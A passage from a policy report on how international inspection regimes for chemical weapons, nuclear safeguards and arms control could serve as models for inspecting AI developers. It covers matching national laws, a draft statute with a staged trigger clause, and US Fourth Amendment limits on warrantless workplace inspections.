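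All this equipment depended on the host's continued cooperation. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency its recordings. Iran removed many of the cameras the next year. US power station rules fill gaps in the data with an unfavourable figure, but the IAEA had no comparable rule to penalise Iran for the missing recordings. The deal is now defunct, and as of November 2026 the agency had been shut out of key Iranian facilities since the war of June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

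### Routine inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent for inspecting private companies. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. By the end of August 2025 they had carried out 4,891 inspections of chemical plants and other industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of...* (2025).

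Governments declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the OPCW chooses which to visit. How much notice a plant gets depends on how dangerous its chemicals are. A plant with chemicals useful for weapons and with limited commercial uses gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspection can last up to 96 hours. A plant that makes the riskier industrial chemicals in bulk, such as phosgene, gets 120 hours' notice and normally a one-day visit. The company briefs the inspectors for at most three hours. They then have unimpeded access to the plant site and can ask questions and examine records, according to a guide by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention.

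OPCW inspectors continuously monitored the destruction of 72,304 tons of declared chemical weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. This is closer to monitoring a training run than occasional plant visits are, because the inspectors followed a particular operation until it ended. States probably found it easier to accept because they were disposing of weapons, whereas an AI developer would have to let inspectors watch it create its most valuable product.

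Routine inspections share the weakness that Iraq exposed. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of everything it had declared, including more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. However, the inspectors could never verify that the declaration was complete, and Syrian forces used chemical weapons after joining. The Convention provides for challenge inspections to address incomplete declarations.

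### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus.

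The timetable comes from an annex to the Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Its deadlines are set in hours from when the team lands.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW's director-general tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives at the airport or other point of entry |
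| By hour 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The state accepts the proposed perimeter around the site or suggests a larger one |
| By hour 36 | The state has brought the team to the perimeter, where inspectors watch the exits and can take samples outside |
| Up to 72 hours after reaching the perimeter | The two sides negotiate; if they can't agree, the state's perimeter stands |
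| By hour 108 | The state must give access inside the perimeter |

The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. With the minimum notice, a reluctant government can keep inspectors out for 120 hours after it learns where they are going. That is five days, two days longer than the July attack on Hugging Face lasted. The limits are tighter at most declared sites, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and get in after a briefing of up to three hours. Including the minimum notice, that makes 39 hours.

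A five-day delay is less of a problem with chemicals than with computers. A factory can't easily remove contaminated pipes while inspectors sample the soil and watch the gates. But the inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Staff could also send the model abroad or delete it without leaving their desks. An AI version of this procedure would have to forbid deletions and transfers from the moment of notice. It would also help if the cloud company or network operator kept separate records that the developer could not alter.

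Even inside the perimeter, the state can limit access to protect secrets and respect its constitution. It must then try to resolve the suspicion another way.

The Convention bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. The accuser can send an observer, who sees only what the host allows. These rules reduce the fear of espionage, but the ban on nationals would make it much harder to find qualified inspectors for AI. If the United States challenged China, the team could not include citizens of either country, and those two countries have the most people who can read the logs of a very large training run.

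### Why no state has asked for one

No country had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation repeated this in October 2025, and there appears to have been no request since, even though there have been accusations of violations. In November 2026, for example, Britain accused Russia of breaking the Convention in Ukraine and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

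Part of the explanation is that inspectors can't open an investigation unless a state asks, as the director-general reminded members in OPCW (2025). The state that asks has to accuse another government and set out the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies obtained it. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can claim to be innocent, even if it used the five days to hide evidence. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that states don't use the procedure when a powerful country protects the suspect.

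Governments have also used the OPCW in less confrontational ways. It has sent teams to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and several other countries under other procedures. Britain asked for its help after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Not everyone thinks these alternatives are adequate. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that states should have requested a challenge inspection after the 2018 chemical attack on Douma, to which the United States, Britain and France responded by bombing Syrian sites.

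A power that nobody has used may still deter cheating, but nobody can tell from a record with no cases. Meanwhile, preparations for using it have suffered. By May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 49 had either issued visas for a year or less or given no usable information about visas. The OPCW also loses experienced inspectors because it limits employment to seven years, though it has recently begun rehiring some.

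### Euratom's right of entry

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) gives its inspectors much stronger powers than the IAEA has. The six founding states of what became the European Union set up Euratom in 1957, and the European Commission now employs its inspectors. Article 81 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets out their powers.

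The Commission must consult a member state before sending an inspector there for the first time, but it doesn't need the state's consent, and that one consultation covers all of the inspector's later visits. Once inspectors have shown their credentials, they must have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the nuclear materials or equipment under safeguards. They have this access to the extent needed to check that nobody is diverting material from its declared use. National officials may accompany inspectors if their government wishes, as long as they don't delay the inspection.

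If someone opposes the inspection, the Commission must apply to the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president has to decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. Euratom has no police of its own, so it relies on the national authorities to force a door, but once the order is issued they are legally required to make sure that the inspector gets in.

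The treaty also binds companies directly. They must describe their installations to the Commission and keep operating records for it. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. It can also put the company under an outside administrator, chosen by agreement with the national government, for up to four months. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court decides otherwise.

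When a plant manager turns an inspector away, the IAEA has to deal with the manager's government, which it can eventually report to the Security Council, while the Commission can deal with the manager directly, through a judge. The IAEA depends on the consent of states case by case, whereas states consented to the Commission's powers in advance. Oddly, the Commission has this power over nuclear plants, but the AI Act gives it no right to enter a laboratory that develops general-purpose models.

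Article 81 of the Euratom treaty would be the best starting point for an AI inspection law, especially its rule that an emergency order can be issued before a judge approves it. But Euratom relies on a court whose decisions national authorities accept, and no such court covers the United States and China. Each country could instead require one of its own courts to hear international inspectors within a fixed time. The treaty's exemption for material that is being specially processed for defence or is in a military establishment would also be hard to copy. Uranium set aside for a submarine is a distinct object, but a developer can train a model for civilian and military customers in the same run, so a similar exemption for AI could cover much of what inspectors most need to see.

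### What the arms control record shows

*Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a two-day event organised by Uppsala University in April 2026, examines which kinds of inspectors states have generally preferred. It uses a database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. It found that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95 per cent) and under 53 per cent of the 38 in multilateral agreements. Of the multilateral mechanisms, another 26 per cent used a body created by the treaty, and 21 per cent used an existing outside body.

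Institutions have a larger share of some tasks. They carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data. Chennery and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors tend to have access to wider areas, while inspectors from the parties examine particular items more closely. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, using the same data, report that institutions use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties do.

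The two teams drew different conclusions for AI, which suggests that the figures do not settle much. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight", apparently between a government and a laboratory, while states prepare for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that bilateral exchanges will not be enough and want a multilateral AI treaty with a new agency modelled on the OPCW.

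The sample is smaller than it looks, because the 99 mechanisms come from only 31 agreements by one team's count and 33 by the other's, and a single treaty can contribute several similar entries. Some of the best-known bilateral treaties in the data are between Washington and Moscow, and what suited those two governments during the Cold War may not suit others. Two rivals with no third party to turn to can also be expected to inspect each other. The database includes only agreements that states managed to conclude. The published shares measure what the texts provide for, so they count the challenge inspection, which nobody has used, and don't show whether inspections caught anyone. The figures are still of some use, but they describe habits in arms control, which is a different activity from a government overseeing its own AI companies.

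### Three designs for AI

The first possibility is that states inspect each other, as the United States and China would under Whole-Lab Inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under a 1987 missile treaty. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the Americans checked what left the factory, while AI inspectors would read engineers' messages, which is much closer to spying.

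The advantages of this design are that each government trusts its own inspectors and that, if one country stops admitting the other's, the other can do the same that day. National law would have to let named foreign officials into private companies with the powers in the model clause, give them visas and protect them from prosecution for doing their job. It should also say whether a company must keep admitting them after their country has suspended its own obligations. Countries outside the deal, including most of those that signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement in September, would learn only what the two powers chose to tell them.

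A new agency could serve all its members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose one that would begin with remote data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This responds well to the OPCW's experience, though states would fight over what should count as a trigger. If the trigger were a data centre using 30 per cent more power than its declared work explains, a hot summer might set it off, and anyone willing to cheat slowly would avoid it by keeping the excess to 25 per cent.

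Each country would need a law that obliges companies to declare their sites and supply the data, recognises such an agency's inspectors, and gives them quick access to a court. Recruiting staff may be harder than obtaining legal powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies.

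In the third design, national regulators inspect the companies and an international agency audits the regulators. Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed a version of this in 2025. His International AI Agency would monitor national rules for the most advanced AI and certify the countries whose rules were good enough. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This import ban would put pressure on countries that buy their chips abroad, but very little on the United States, whose companies design most of them. It would also put less pressure on China as China makes more of its own chips.

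Belfield's design requires the least national law on foreign inspectors and the most on domestic ones. Each country would need a regulator with the full set of inspection powers. The United States has no such regulator for AI. The law would also have to let the regulator show its files to the agency, and let the agency's auditors join inspections and re-examine some companies of their own choosing. Without that last right, a regulator that wanted to protect a national champion could give the auditors a file that showed no violations. The IAEA already works partly this way. It starts from each state's own accounts and checks them with independent measurements.

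National regulators can act faster because their inspectors are already in the country and can go to a judge they know, but foreign inspectors are better for trust between rivals. European nuclear plants have both kinds, because the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards under a joint agreement with Euratom. According to the preamble, in a copy published by Law Insider, the agreement was to leave the rights and obligations of those states and the Community unaffected. An AI treaty could borrow that arrangement: national or European law would provide the power to enter, and a second set of inspectors would check the work of the first.

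## How countries could pass matching laws

International inspectors enter companies under national law, so an AI inspectorate that covers ten countries needs ten laws that give it much the same powers, ideally from the same date. Governments have already passed such laws for chemical plants and nuclear sites. Britain gave inspectors the rights listed in the treaty, while the United States added its own exceptions.

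### From the treaty to the factory gate

A state that signs a treaty normally still has to ratify it, and its constitution determines who must agree. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. The British government must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can object. The treaty then takes effect once the conditions in its text are met. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came from Hungary in late 1996, according to the law journal DJILP.

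In the Netherlands, treaty provisions that are precise enough to bind individuals become law once the government publishes them. In Britain, a treaty creates no duties for a company until Parliament passes an Act. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas (2008) that courts can enforce a treaty as domestic law only if the treaty was meant to have that effect or Congress has passed a law to implement it.

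Even where a treaty applies directly, a country usually needs a statute to set the penalty for refusing an inspector. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states draft such laws, therefore particularly stresses penal legislation in its guide *National Implementation Measures*.

Each member of the Convention also names a national authority to deal with the OPCW and with companies. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It collects information on certain toxic chemicals from companies and universities and declares it to the OPCW. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, but companies send their declarations to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau says it aims to demonstrate American compliance, protect business secrets as far as possible and keep costs to companies low. A national authority for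 AI would face the same pressure to protect companies' secrets and limit their costs while demonstrating compliance, especially if it were inside a ministry whose main job is to promote the industry.

### Britain's two statutes

The simplest way to get matching AI laws is for negotiators to write the inspection rules once, in a treaty annex, and for every national statute to refer to it. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, passed a year before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, works this way. For each inspection, a minister issues a written authorisation that names the inspectors and describes the area they may visit. Inside that area, they have whatever rights of access, entry and inspection the Convention's verification annex gives them. The Act doesn't list these rights itself, so British law cannot fall short of the annex by accident. New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)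 Act 1996* defines international inspectors by reference to the same annex. Britain had already used the same kind of written authorisation in its *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*.

Under the 1996 Act, police officers may use reasonable force to help carry out an inspection. Courts can fine anyone who obstructs the inspectors or tampers with equipment they have installed. The inspectors have many of the immunities diplomats have, including immunity from arrest, and nobody may open their samples or charge customs duty on them.

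The Act also requires any court challenge that would delay an inspection to wait until the inspection is over. That is tolerable when an inspection lasts a few days, but inspectors stationed at an AI company might stay for years, and the company would have no remedy in the meantime. An AI statute could let a judge hear the company's complaint at once while the inspectors keep working.

The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* gives IAEA inspectors their rights under Britain's Additional Protocol without requiring a new authorisation for each visit. It covers the gathering of information more thoroughly than the chemical weapons law does. Britain's nuclear regulator can demand any information it reasonably believes the country has to report to the IAEA, including information about events before the Act took effect, and people can't withhold it because of a duty of secrecy. Ministers can also require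 everyone who fits a certain description to identify themselves. That power would be useful for AI, because a regulator may not know who has rented enough chips to become a covered developer.

Obstructing an inspector under the 2000 Act leads only to a fine, but lying to one or unlawfully disclosing a company's information can lead to two years in prison. Directors are personally liable if they consented to an offence or let it happen through neglect.

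Parliament passed this Act before the treaty it implements took effect. Britain signed its protocol in September 1998 and passed the Act in May 2000, but ministers brought the Act into force only after the protocol was in force, according to ONR, the nuclear regulator. Britain needed a new protocol when it left Euratom, and that protocol has applied since 31 December 2020, according to ONR's *Additional protocol with the IAEA*. The same Act implements the new protocol, with new dates in its definitions.

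### What Congress changed

Congress was much more worried about what inspectors might do to American companies, so the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* differs from the British laws on almost every practical point.

| | Britain, chemical (1996) | Britain, nuclear (2000) | United States, chemical (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to inspect | A minister authorises each inspection | Standing right of access | The national authority authorises each inspection |
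| What inspectors may examine | Whatever the treaty annex allows | Whatever the protocol allows | Anything relevant to compliance, except listed data that the Convention does not require |
| Who accompanies them | An official escort | An official, if the regulator wishes | An FBI agent, always; never staff of the environmental or workplace safety agencies |
| If the owner says no | Offence; police may help | Offence; police may help | The government needs a warrant |
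| Penalty for obstruction | Fine | Fine | Up to $25,000 a day, a year in prison, or both |
| Government's power to refuse | None stated, though the minister "may" authorise | None stated | The president may refuse on national security grounds |

The president's power is the most serious exception. The Convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who blocked one would break the treaty while obeying American law. A British minister could also break the treaty by declining to sign an authorisation, but Parliament gave ministers no ground for refusing. An American-style exception in an AI law would weaken inspectors' position, because the leading American developers also work for the armed forces and a president could connect almost any of their models with national security.

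The ban on sending samples abroad began in the Senate, which approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 with 28 conditions, according to Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Under one condition, the president certified in *House Document 105-77* that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Congress then wrote the ban into the 1998 Act. Inspectors can still have samples analysed in an American laboratory, but if other members suspected the United States of a violation, they would have to rely on a laboratory in that country.

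A similar ban on exporting logs or meter readings would harm real-time inspection more, because the inspectorate could not send live data to its headquarters and would need a staffed monitoring room in every country. Inspectors could still seal copies on the premises and take away hashes, as long as the law did not treat a hash as a sample.

Other American exceptions would cause trouble if Congress copied them into an AI law. Inspections do not normally extend to research data, which is most of what inspectors need to see at an AI company. The Act does allow inspection of research data when the Convention requires it, so an AI treaty would have to list training code and experiment logs explicitly. The president can also reject an inspector who would pose a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision. That description could cover almost any foreigner who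 understands how to train a large model.

The U.S. Senate's 1997 resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the president to submit any amendment adopted by an amendment conference to the Senate as a new treaty. Under a similar condition, each change to a compute threshold in the main text of an AI treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. It would be better to put the threshold in a technical annex that members can update more easily. The resolution also restricts the intelligence that the United States can share with the OPCW, and an AI inspectorate would probably depend on such intelligence to find undeclared sites.

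American law does more than British law for a company that thinks an inspector has stolen its secrets. The company can sue the United States, which gives up its immunity in such cases. Once the company has presented enough evidence to support its claim, the government has to disprove the claim. The government can try to recover any damages it pays, and it must impose sanctions of at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct made it liable. This is a sensible way to reassure companies, although a stolen AI model could cost the Treasury far more than a stolen chemical formula.

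These penalties would be too low to deter AI companies. At $25,000 a day, a company that refused inspectors throughout a 90-day training run would owe $2.25 million in civil penalties, less than it would cost to rent 100,000 chips for half a day at $2 an hour each. The threat of prison might do more to deter its managers.

### How long legislatures take

The Senate approved the Convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, and the president issued an executive order in June 1999, according to the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The order came 26 months after the Senate's vote, even though the Senate had approved the Convention by a large majority.

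Many countries have taken much longer. At the end of July 2025, 130 of the Convention's 193 members had laws covering all seven measures that the OPCW treats as a minimum, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The seven measures are definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on chemicals, a national authority, a legal basis for regulations, and criminal law that covers acts abroad. Another 36 members had covered only some of these, and 27 had no law or had not reported one. All but one of the 193 members had named a national authority, which is usually much easier than passing a law.

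Progress is now very slow. The number of members with full legislation was 122 in OPCW (2022) and 128 in OPCW (2024), and has since risen to 130, an increase of fewer than three countries a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 would finish in the late 2040s, half a century after the Convention took effect. The true count could be somewhat better or worse, because countries report on themselves and only 9 of the 27 without a reported law answered the OPCW's latest questionnaire.

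These figures overstate the problem for AI in one respect. Many of the late countries have little or no chemical industry, so they have little reason to hurry. Only a handful of countries have companies that train the most capable models, and an inspectorate could start with them. But a developer can rent chips in another country within weeks, whereas chemical plants are hard to move. A country with no AI industry could therefore attract developers because it has no inspection law. The OPCW also says that some countries with chemical plants they must declare have yet to report the additional laws that these plants require.

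### Treaty, model law or EU regulation

Governments could again sign a treaty that obliges each member to legislate, this time with a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For example, a member without an adequate law after two years might lose its vote in the inspectorate's council. Of the four routes, only a treaty gives international inspectors a mandate from all its members. But negotiating one between rivals may take years, and the Convention took more than four years to enter into force after signature.

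A model law is quicker. Experts draft a statute that countries can then adopt. About 90 states, for example, have based their arbitration law on a 1985 United Nations text. But no country has to adopt a model law or keep to its wording, and even countries that start from good examples can end up with very different laws. OPCW's *Legislation Compendium* collects the laws of countries with comprehensive legislation to help others with drafting. Albania's entry is a single law on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas Andorra's includes its penal code, a decree on firearms and laws on industrial safety and data protection. Both may work well, but an inspector would have to read the Andorran laws together to learn her powers. A model law would be most useful as an attachment to a treaty, for governments without the staff to draft their own.

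The European Union can create the same law in 27 countries. An EU regulation applies directly to companies, without national implementing acts, and could give the Commission the power to enter AI laboratories, which the AI Act does not. The AI Act took over three years from proposal to adoption, which is fast for 27 countries. National governments still have some work to do after adoption, such as naming authorities, and many missed the AI Act's August 2025 deadline for that. The larger difficulties are that the EU cannot authorise anyone to enter a laboratory in California or Beijing, and that national security remains the responsibility of its member states.

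### Parallel laws and the minimum tax

Countries could also pass similar statutes without a treaty, as they did with the global minimum tax. In October 2021, more than 130 governments agreed to tax the profits of large multinational companies at a rate of at least 15 per cent. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that hosted the talks, published model rules that December. No country had to adopt the rules, but any that did was expected to follow them closely. The first laws took effect around the start of 2024, just over two years after the agreement.

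The tax had a backstop that made staying out costly. Suppose a company earns €100 million through a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax. Leaving aside a deduction for staff and buildings, the parent company's home country can collect the missing €15 million. If that country has not adopted the rules, others where the company operates can collect it instead, in proportion to the company's staff and physical assets there. A country with 60 per cent of both would get €9 million. The company pays the same either way, so its home government only loses revenue by staying out. The country with no corporate tax can also claim the €15 million first by introducing its own top-up tax, as Bahrain did in 2025.

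The United States did not adopt the rules, and its government objected when other countries prepared to use the backstop on American companies. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from those countries, but dropped it after the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed in June to exempt companies based in the United States. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies still owe any top-up taxes charged by the countries where they earn profits, but other governments no longer use the backstop to collect what the United States does not. The exemption greatly weakened the pressure on the United States to adopt the rules, and it gave other large countries a reason to ask for the same treatment.

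An AI backstop could work similarly. If a developer's home country had no equivalent law, any participating country where the developer had staff, chips or customers could demand its training records from all countries. Even without an exemption, this would be weaker than the tax version, because any country can collect missing tax, but only the country that hosts a data centre can let inspectors in. Exempting American companies would defeat most of the backstop's purpose, because it would not cover the leading American developers.

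Parallel laws are still the best way for a few willing countries to start, because they need no new organisation and can later be used to implement a treaty. They are unlikely to bring in the United States or China against its will. For both to join, each government would have to want to inspect the other enough to accept inspections at home.

### An outline of a matching statute

The following outline would suit a treaty or a set of parallel laws. It assumes three participating countries, A, B and C, and is written for A.

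1. This Act applies to the covered developers defined in the common annex. Changes to the annex take effect after 60 days unless the legislature objects.
2. The national authority accredits inspectors within 30 days and may escort them but not delay them.
3. Covered developers, and data centres that supply them, must register and preserve the records listed in the annex.
4. Accredited inspectors have the powers in the model clause.
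5. Inspectors have immunity for official acts. The state compensates a company for secrets they disclose unlawfully.
6. Obstruction, false statements and tampering are offences. Directors who allow them are also liable.
7. The Act covers any developer that directs AI development from this country, wherever the chips are.
8. The national authority accepts the findings of inspectors who work under an equivalent law.
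9. The Act starts in two stages, as set out below.

The ninth section is the trigger clause. It might read:

> (a) Sections 1, 2, 3 and 6 take effect when this Act becomes law.
>
> (b) The other sections take effect 60 days after the Equivalence Panel certifies that B and C have each enacted an equivalent law.
>
> (c) The Panel must count a law as enacted even if part of it is not yet in effect solely because the other named countries have not enacted their laws.
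>
> (d) A law is equivalent if it covers the same developers, gives inspectors at least the same powers, sets penalties that would deter refusal, and permits refusal only where the annex permits it.
>
> (e) If the Panel has issued no certificate within 24 months of the countries' agreement, the legislature must vote within 30 days on whether to bring the other sections into effect without one of the named countries.

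Paragraph (a) lets the regulator identify developers before inspectors arrive, and it preserves evidence that the inspectors may need later. Paragraph (c) prevents a deadlock. If each country's law took effect only once the other's was in force, neither would ever take effect.

Paragraph (e) is there because requiring every country on a list to ratify gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force 30 years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this by accepting any 65 ratifications. For AI, countries that train no large models could too easily satisfy a simple count, so it makes sense to name the important countries but let the others go ahead if one holds out. If the holdout were the United States or China, the other countries' legislatures might well see no point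 in starting.

### Three countries, one of them late

Suppose A and B each have leading AI companies, while C has none but has cheap electricity and several very large data centres. They agree in January 2028 to pass the statute.

| Date | What happens | What inspectors can do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | A passes the law | Nothing yet; A's developers register and keep records |
| March 2029 | B passes the law | Nothing yet; the same duties start in B |
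| January 2030 | C has no law, and the legislatures of A and B vote to go ahead | Enter sites in A and B once the countries' agreed start date arrives in March |
| June 2030 | A company from A rents 100,000 chips in C | Read its records and question its staff in A, but not enter the data centre |
| February 2031 | C passes a weaker law | Enter some sites in C, unless its minister objects |

C's law has a compute threshold of 10^27 FLOP a year, ten times the threshold in A and B, and lets a minister refuse any inspection on economic grounds. If the rented chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The company would reach A's threshold in 29 days and C's in 289. It could therefore use the cluster for nine months of every year before C's inspectors had the right to enter.

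The panel should not certify C's law, since it fails on both the developers it covers and the grounds for refusal. A weak law in C is still better than none, because A and B could use any reports from C's inspectors as evidence. But if they certified the law, A's companies would have a good argument for the same threshold at home, and B's would soon ask for it too.

C might also pass the right law but fail to apply it. The panel would then have to withdraw the certificate, and A and B would need to decide beforehand whether their own inspections would stop as a result. Stopping them at once would punish C very little and leave everyone without information, so it would be better to continue them for a fixed period while the three governments negotiate.

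### Checking and recognising each other's laws

The equivalence panel could start with the text of each law, as countries do for the minimum tax. Under that tax, governments first certify their own rules, and others accept them provisionally until a fuller review, which gets the system running quickly. For AI inspection, the panel should then collect figures on how many hours inspectors waited at each site, how many candidates the government rejected, and what penalties companies paid. Panel members should not judge their own country's law.

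Once two countries have judged their inspections equivalent, they can recognise each other's. Neither then has to send a second team to a company with offices in both countries, and the company does not have to answer the same questions twice. The United States and the European Union agreed to do this for medicine factories in 1998, but put the agreement into practice only after revising it in 2017. American regulators did not finish approving the inspectorates of all the EU's members until 2019. The process took this long even though the governments were friendly and had long experience of inspecting factories.

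AI inspectorates would have no such experience to assess. To be cautious, countries could first recognise each other's findings of fact, such as how many chips a site contains or which jobs ran in May, and keep the right to inspect a site again. They should be slower to accept another country's judgement that a model is safe, at least until their inspectors have worked together for a while, and rivals may never accept each other's judgements.

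### Federal countries

In a federation, the government that signs a treaty may not have the power to carry out all of it. A 1937 ruling bars Canada's federal parliament from legislating on provincial matters merely because a treaty requires it. Parliament could probably regulate training runs, but protecting most employees who talk to inspectors would be largely up to the provinces. Australia's constitution, by contrast, lets the federal parliament implement treaties on subjects that would otherwise belong to the states.

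The United States has less difficulty, because Congress can regulate companies that do business across state lines. But Congress has to be explicit about what a law covers. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Convention's implementing act to a woman who had put toxic chemicals on a rival's door and mailbox, because Congress had not clearly said that the act covered such local crimes. An AI statute should therefore specify which state laws it replaces. If it replaced California's reporting duties before the trigger clause started federal inspections, regulators would know less than they do now. California could pass its own inspection law in the meantime, although it cannot conclude a treaty.

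Matching laws also need to cover small territories. Parliament's chemical weapons law did not automatically apply in Jersey, which makes its own laws on most subjects. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998* extended it to the island and to companies incorporated there. Without a similar step for AI, a developer might set up a subsidiary in such a territory to rent its chips.

### Companies that train abroad

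Section 7 of the outline covers a developer that keeps its engineers in country A but rents chips abroad, so its records and staff in A remain open to inspection. Inspectors could also check its job logs against the cloud company's invoices.

They still could not inspect the hardware. A's law might require the developer to rent only from data centres that agree by contract to admit inspectors, but the host government would have to consent too. International law generally bars officials from exercising their powers in another state without its permission, and some countries make doing so a crime. Switzerland, for instance, punishes people who carry out official acts for a foreign state on its soil without authorisation. If C refused permission, A could forbid its developers to carry out covered training there. C would then lose the business, which might persuade it more effectively than further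 talks. Withholding chips from countries that refuse would be a harsher measure and is a matter for enforcement.

A company could also move abroad, but few would do so just to avoid inspectors, because they would have to persuade their researchers to follow and find enough chips and electricity. Sections 4 and 7 would no longer apply to a company that moved. Country A could still set conditions for selling the company's models in A, as the EU does with American developers, but those conditions would not cover the company's best model if it was kept for internal use. A would then depend on the new host country's inspection law, if it had one.

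## Constitutional and human-rights limits

If every country passed the statute outlined in the previous section, companies could still ask the courts to strike down parts of it. Their main target would probably be a clause like this one, without which there is no real-time access:

> Inspectors may be present at a covered developer's premises at any hour and may read its internal logs and messages live, without a warrant for each inspection.

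An American court would probably reject the clause in that form. European courts would ask who oversees the inspectors. In China the main obstacles are laws on secrecy and data, which the government can change.

### Warrants for workplace inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches of business premises as well as homes. An inspector does not need a warrant if the company consents, and most companies do. The difficult cases arise when a company refuses.

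The leading case on workplace inspections is the Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A federal safety inspector asked to inspect a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, which the agency's selection process had picked without any complaint against it. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, although the workplace safety law let inspectors enter without delay. The Court ruled in Barlow's favour because the law left inspectors in the field almost free to choose whom to search and when.

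However, the warrant the Court required is easy to get. A judge can issue an administrative warrant without evidence that the company has broken a rule, as long as the agency chose the company under a neutral plan, for example one based on industry and the desired frequency of visits. The judge can also issue it without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

The Supreme Court was stricter about documents, which contain most of what an AI inspector needs. The Labor Department had claimed that its inspectors could go through a company's files without a warrant if the files were related to the inspection. The Court rejected this and said that defining the search carefully is particularly important when documents are involved.

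### The exception for closely regulated industries

In some industries, inspectors need no warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard that took cars apart. Police officers asked for its licence and its record of cars and parts, and learned that the owner had neither. They then checked serial numbers in the yard and found stolen vehicles. The Court reasoned that because New York regulated such junkyards closely, their owners could expect less privacy than owners of other businesses.

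Even in a closely regulated industry, a warrantless inspection must meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will happen and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The AI clause would probably meet the first two conditions. Preventing AI agents from attacking other companies is at least as substantial an interest as preventing car theft, and surprise inspections matter more than in a junkyard because logs are easier to destroy than cars. The third condition is harder to meet, because the clause lets inspectors come at any hour and read every message. New York's officers could come only during business hours and could examine only the required records and the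 vehicles and parts that those records covered. A court might accept night visits, because training runs continue overnight and the Supreme Court did not insist on a maximum number of inspections. A judge would be much less likely to accept that a law limits the scope of a search when inspectors can read everything.

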